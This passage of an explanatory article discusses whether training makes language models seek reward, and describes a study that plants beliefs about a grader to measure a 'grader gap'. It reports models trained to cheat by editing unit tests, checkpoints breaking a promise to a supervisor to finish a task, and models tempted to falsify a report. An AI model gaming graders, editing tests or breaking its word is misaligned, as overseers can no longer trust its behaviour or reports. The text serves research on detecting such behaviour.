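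This applies to learned reward models, which always contain errors. Suppose the most helpful answer scores highest on 95% of prompts, and a flattering but less accurate answer scores highest on the rest. A policy that is always helpful misses the top score on 5% of prompts, while one that predicts the reward model's score can get the top score on all of them. But a policy that is helpful on the 95% and has learned to flatter on the other 5% would score equally well, without any concept of a reward model. We therefore can't tell from the argument from selection which of these last two policies a real run produces.

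Two further points weaken the case that reward-seeking is unlikely. A training algorithm that only strengthens past behaviour can still produce a policy that pursues reward when in use. For instance, a network that receives its recent rewards as input can learn to switch to another option after several failures, and it can still do this once its weights are frozen. Language models are also trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so some of their reasoning may concern the grader from the start. Training can then strengthen that reasoning just as it strengthened the goblins.

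### Testing whether behaviour follows the grader

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one trying to satisfy the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore change what a model believes about its grader and measure whether the model's behaviour also changes. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, is a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research.

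The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as articles, memos and papers, about a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other version reverses these preferences. The documents describe only what the grader and users prefer, never how an AI model behaves, so that the model has no behaviour to copy from them. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each version, then give both copies ordinary coding tasks.

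Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the project, define the grader gap as

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here $R$ is how often the code has feature $f$, such as list comprehensions. The first term comes from the copy that learned that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite, and the second from the copy that learned the reverse. A positive gap means the model's code tends to match the grader's preference rather than the other party's.

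The second party is necessary because models infer one party's preference from another's. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned only that a fictional EU law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would support the law and started writing comprehensions. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt was also a problem, because models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

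To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

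They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than that.

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, before any safety training. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding habits, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the o3 run, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on the short Python tasks,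 but results were mixed on some longer ones.

Another test made honesty conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its assignment only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
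|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it learned from any documents, so the large gap comes mainly from the other copy, which became honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty seems to depend on that belief about the grader, since documents in which the leadership wanted honesty had hardly any effect. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, which tempted models to falsify a report.

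Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does. They count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it wants approval for its own sake or to achieve something else. The coding-style results don't meet Turner's test, because either style completes the task. The late checkpoint came closer to meeting it after learning that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. It kept its promise 91% of the time, which meant giving up the task. But a model may have other reasons to keep a promise, and the early checkpoint did so 76% of the time with the same belief.

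The results are compatible with Turner's account of how training works. Even if the score only weights the update, it can strengthen a habit of asking what the grader wants when that habit produces high-scoring answers. In practice, this habit matters more than mentioning goblins, because the resulting behaviour can change as soon as the model forms a different belief about who is grading it. It is also much harder to detect than goblins, which a word counter can find, because a reward-seeking model may look well behaved on every measure in the training log.

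The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to find a fine-tuning recipe that worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs. They suggest that a sudden rise in the gap could give early warning of reward hacking during a run, but they haven't tested this. None of their experiments isolates the effect of a learned preference model. To do that, a team could train a policy on a preference model and save several checkpoints. They could then teach some copies of each checkpoint that the reward model prefers short answers and users prefer long ones, and teach other copies the reverse. If the answer lengths of copies from later checkpoints followed the reward model's supposed preference more closely, preference tuning would also be increasing reward-seeking.
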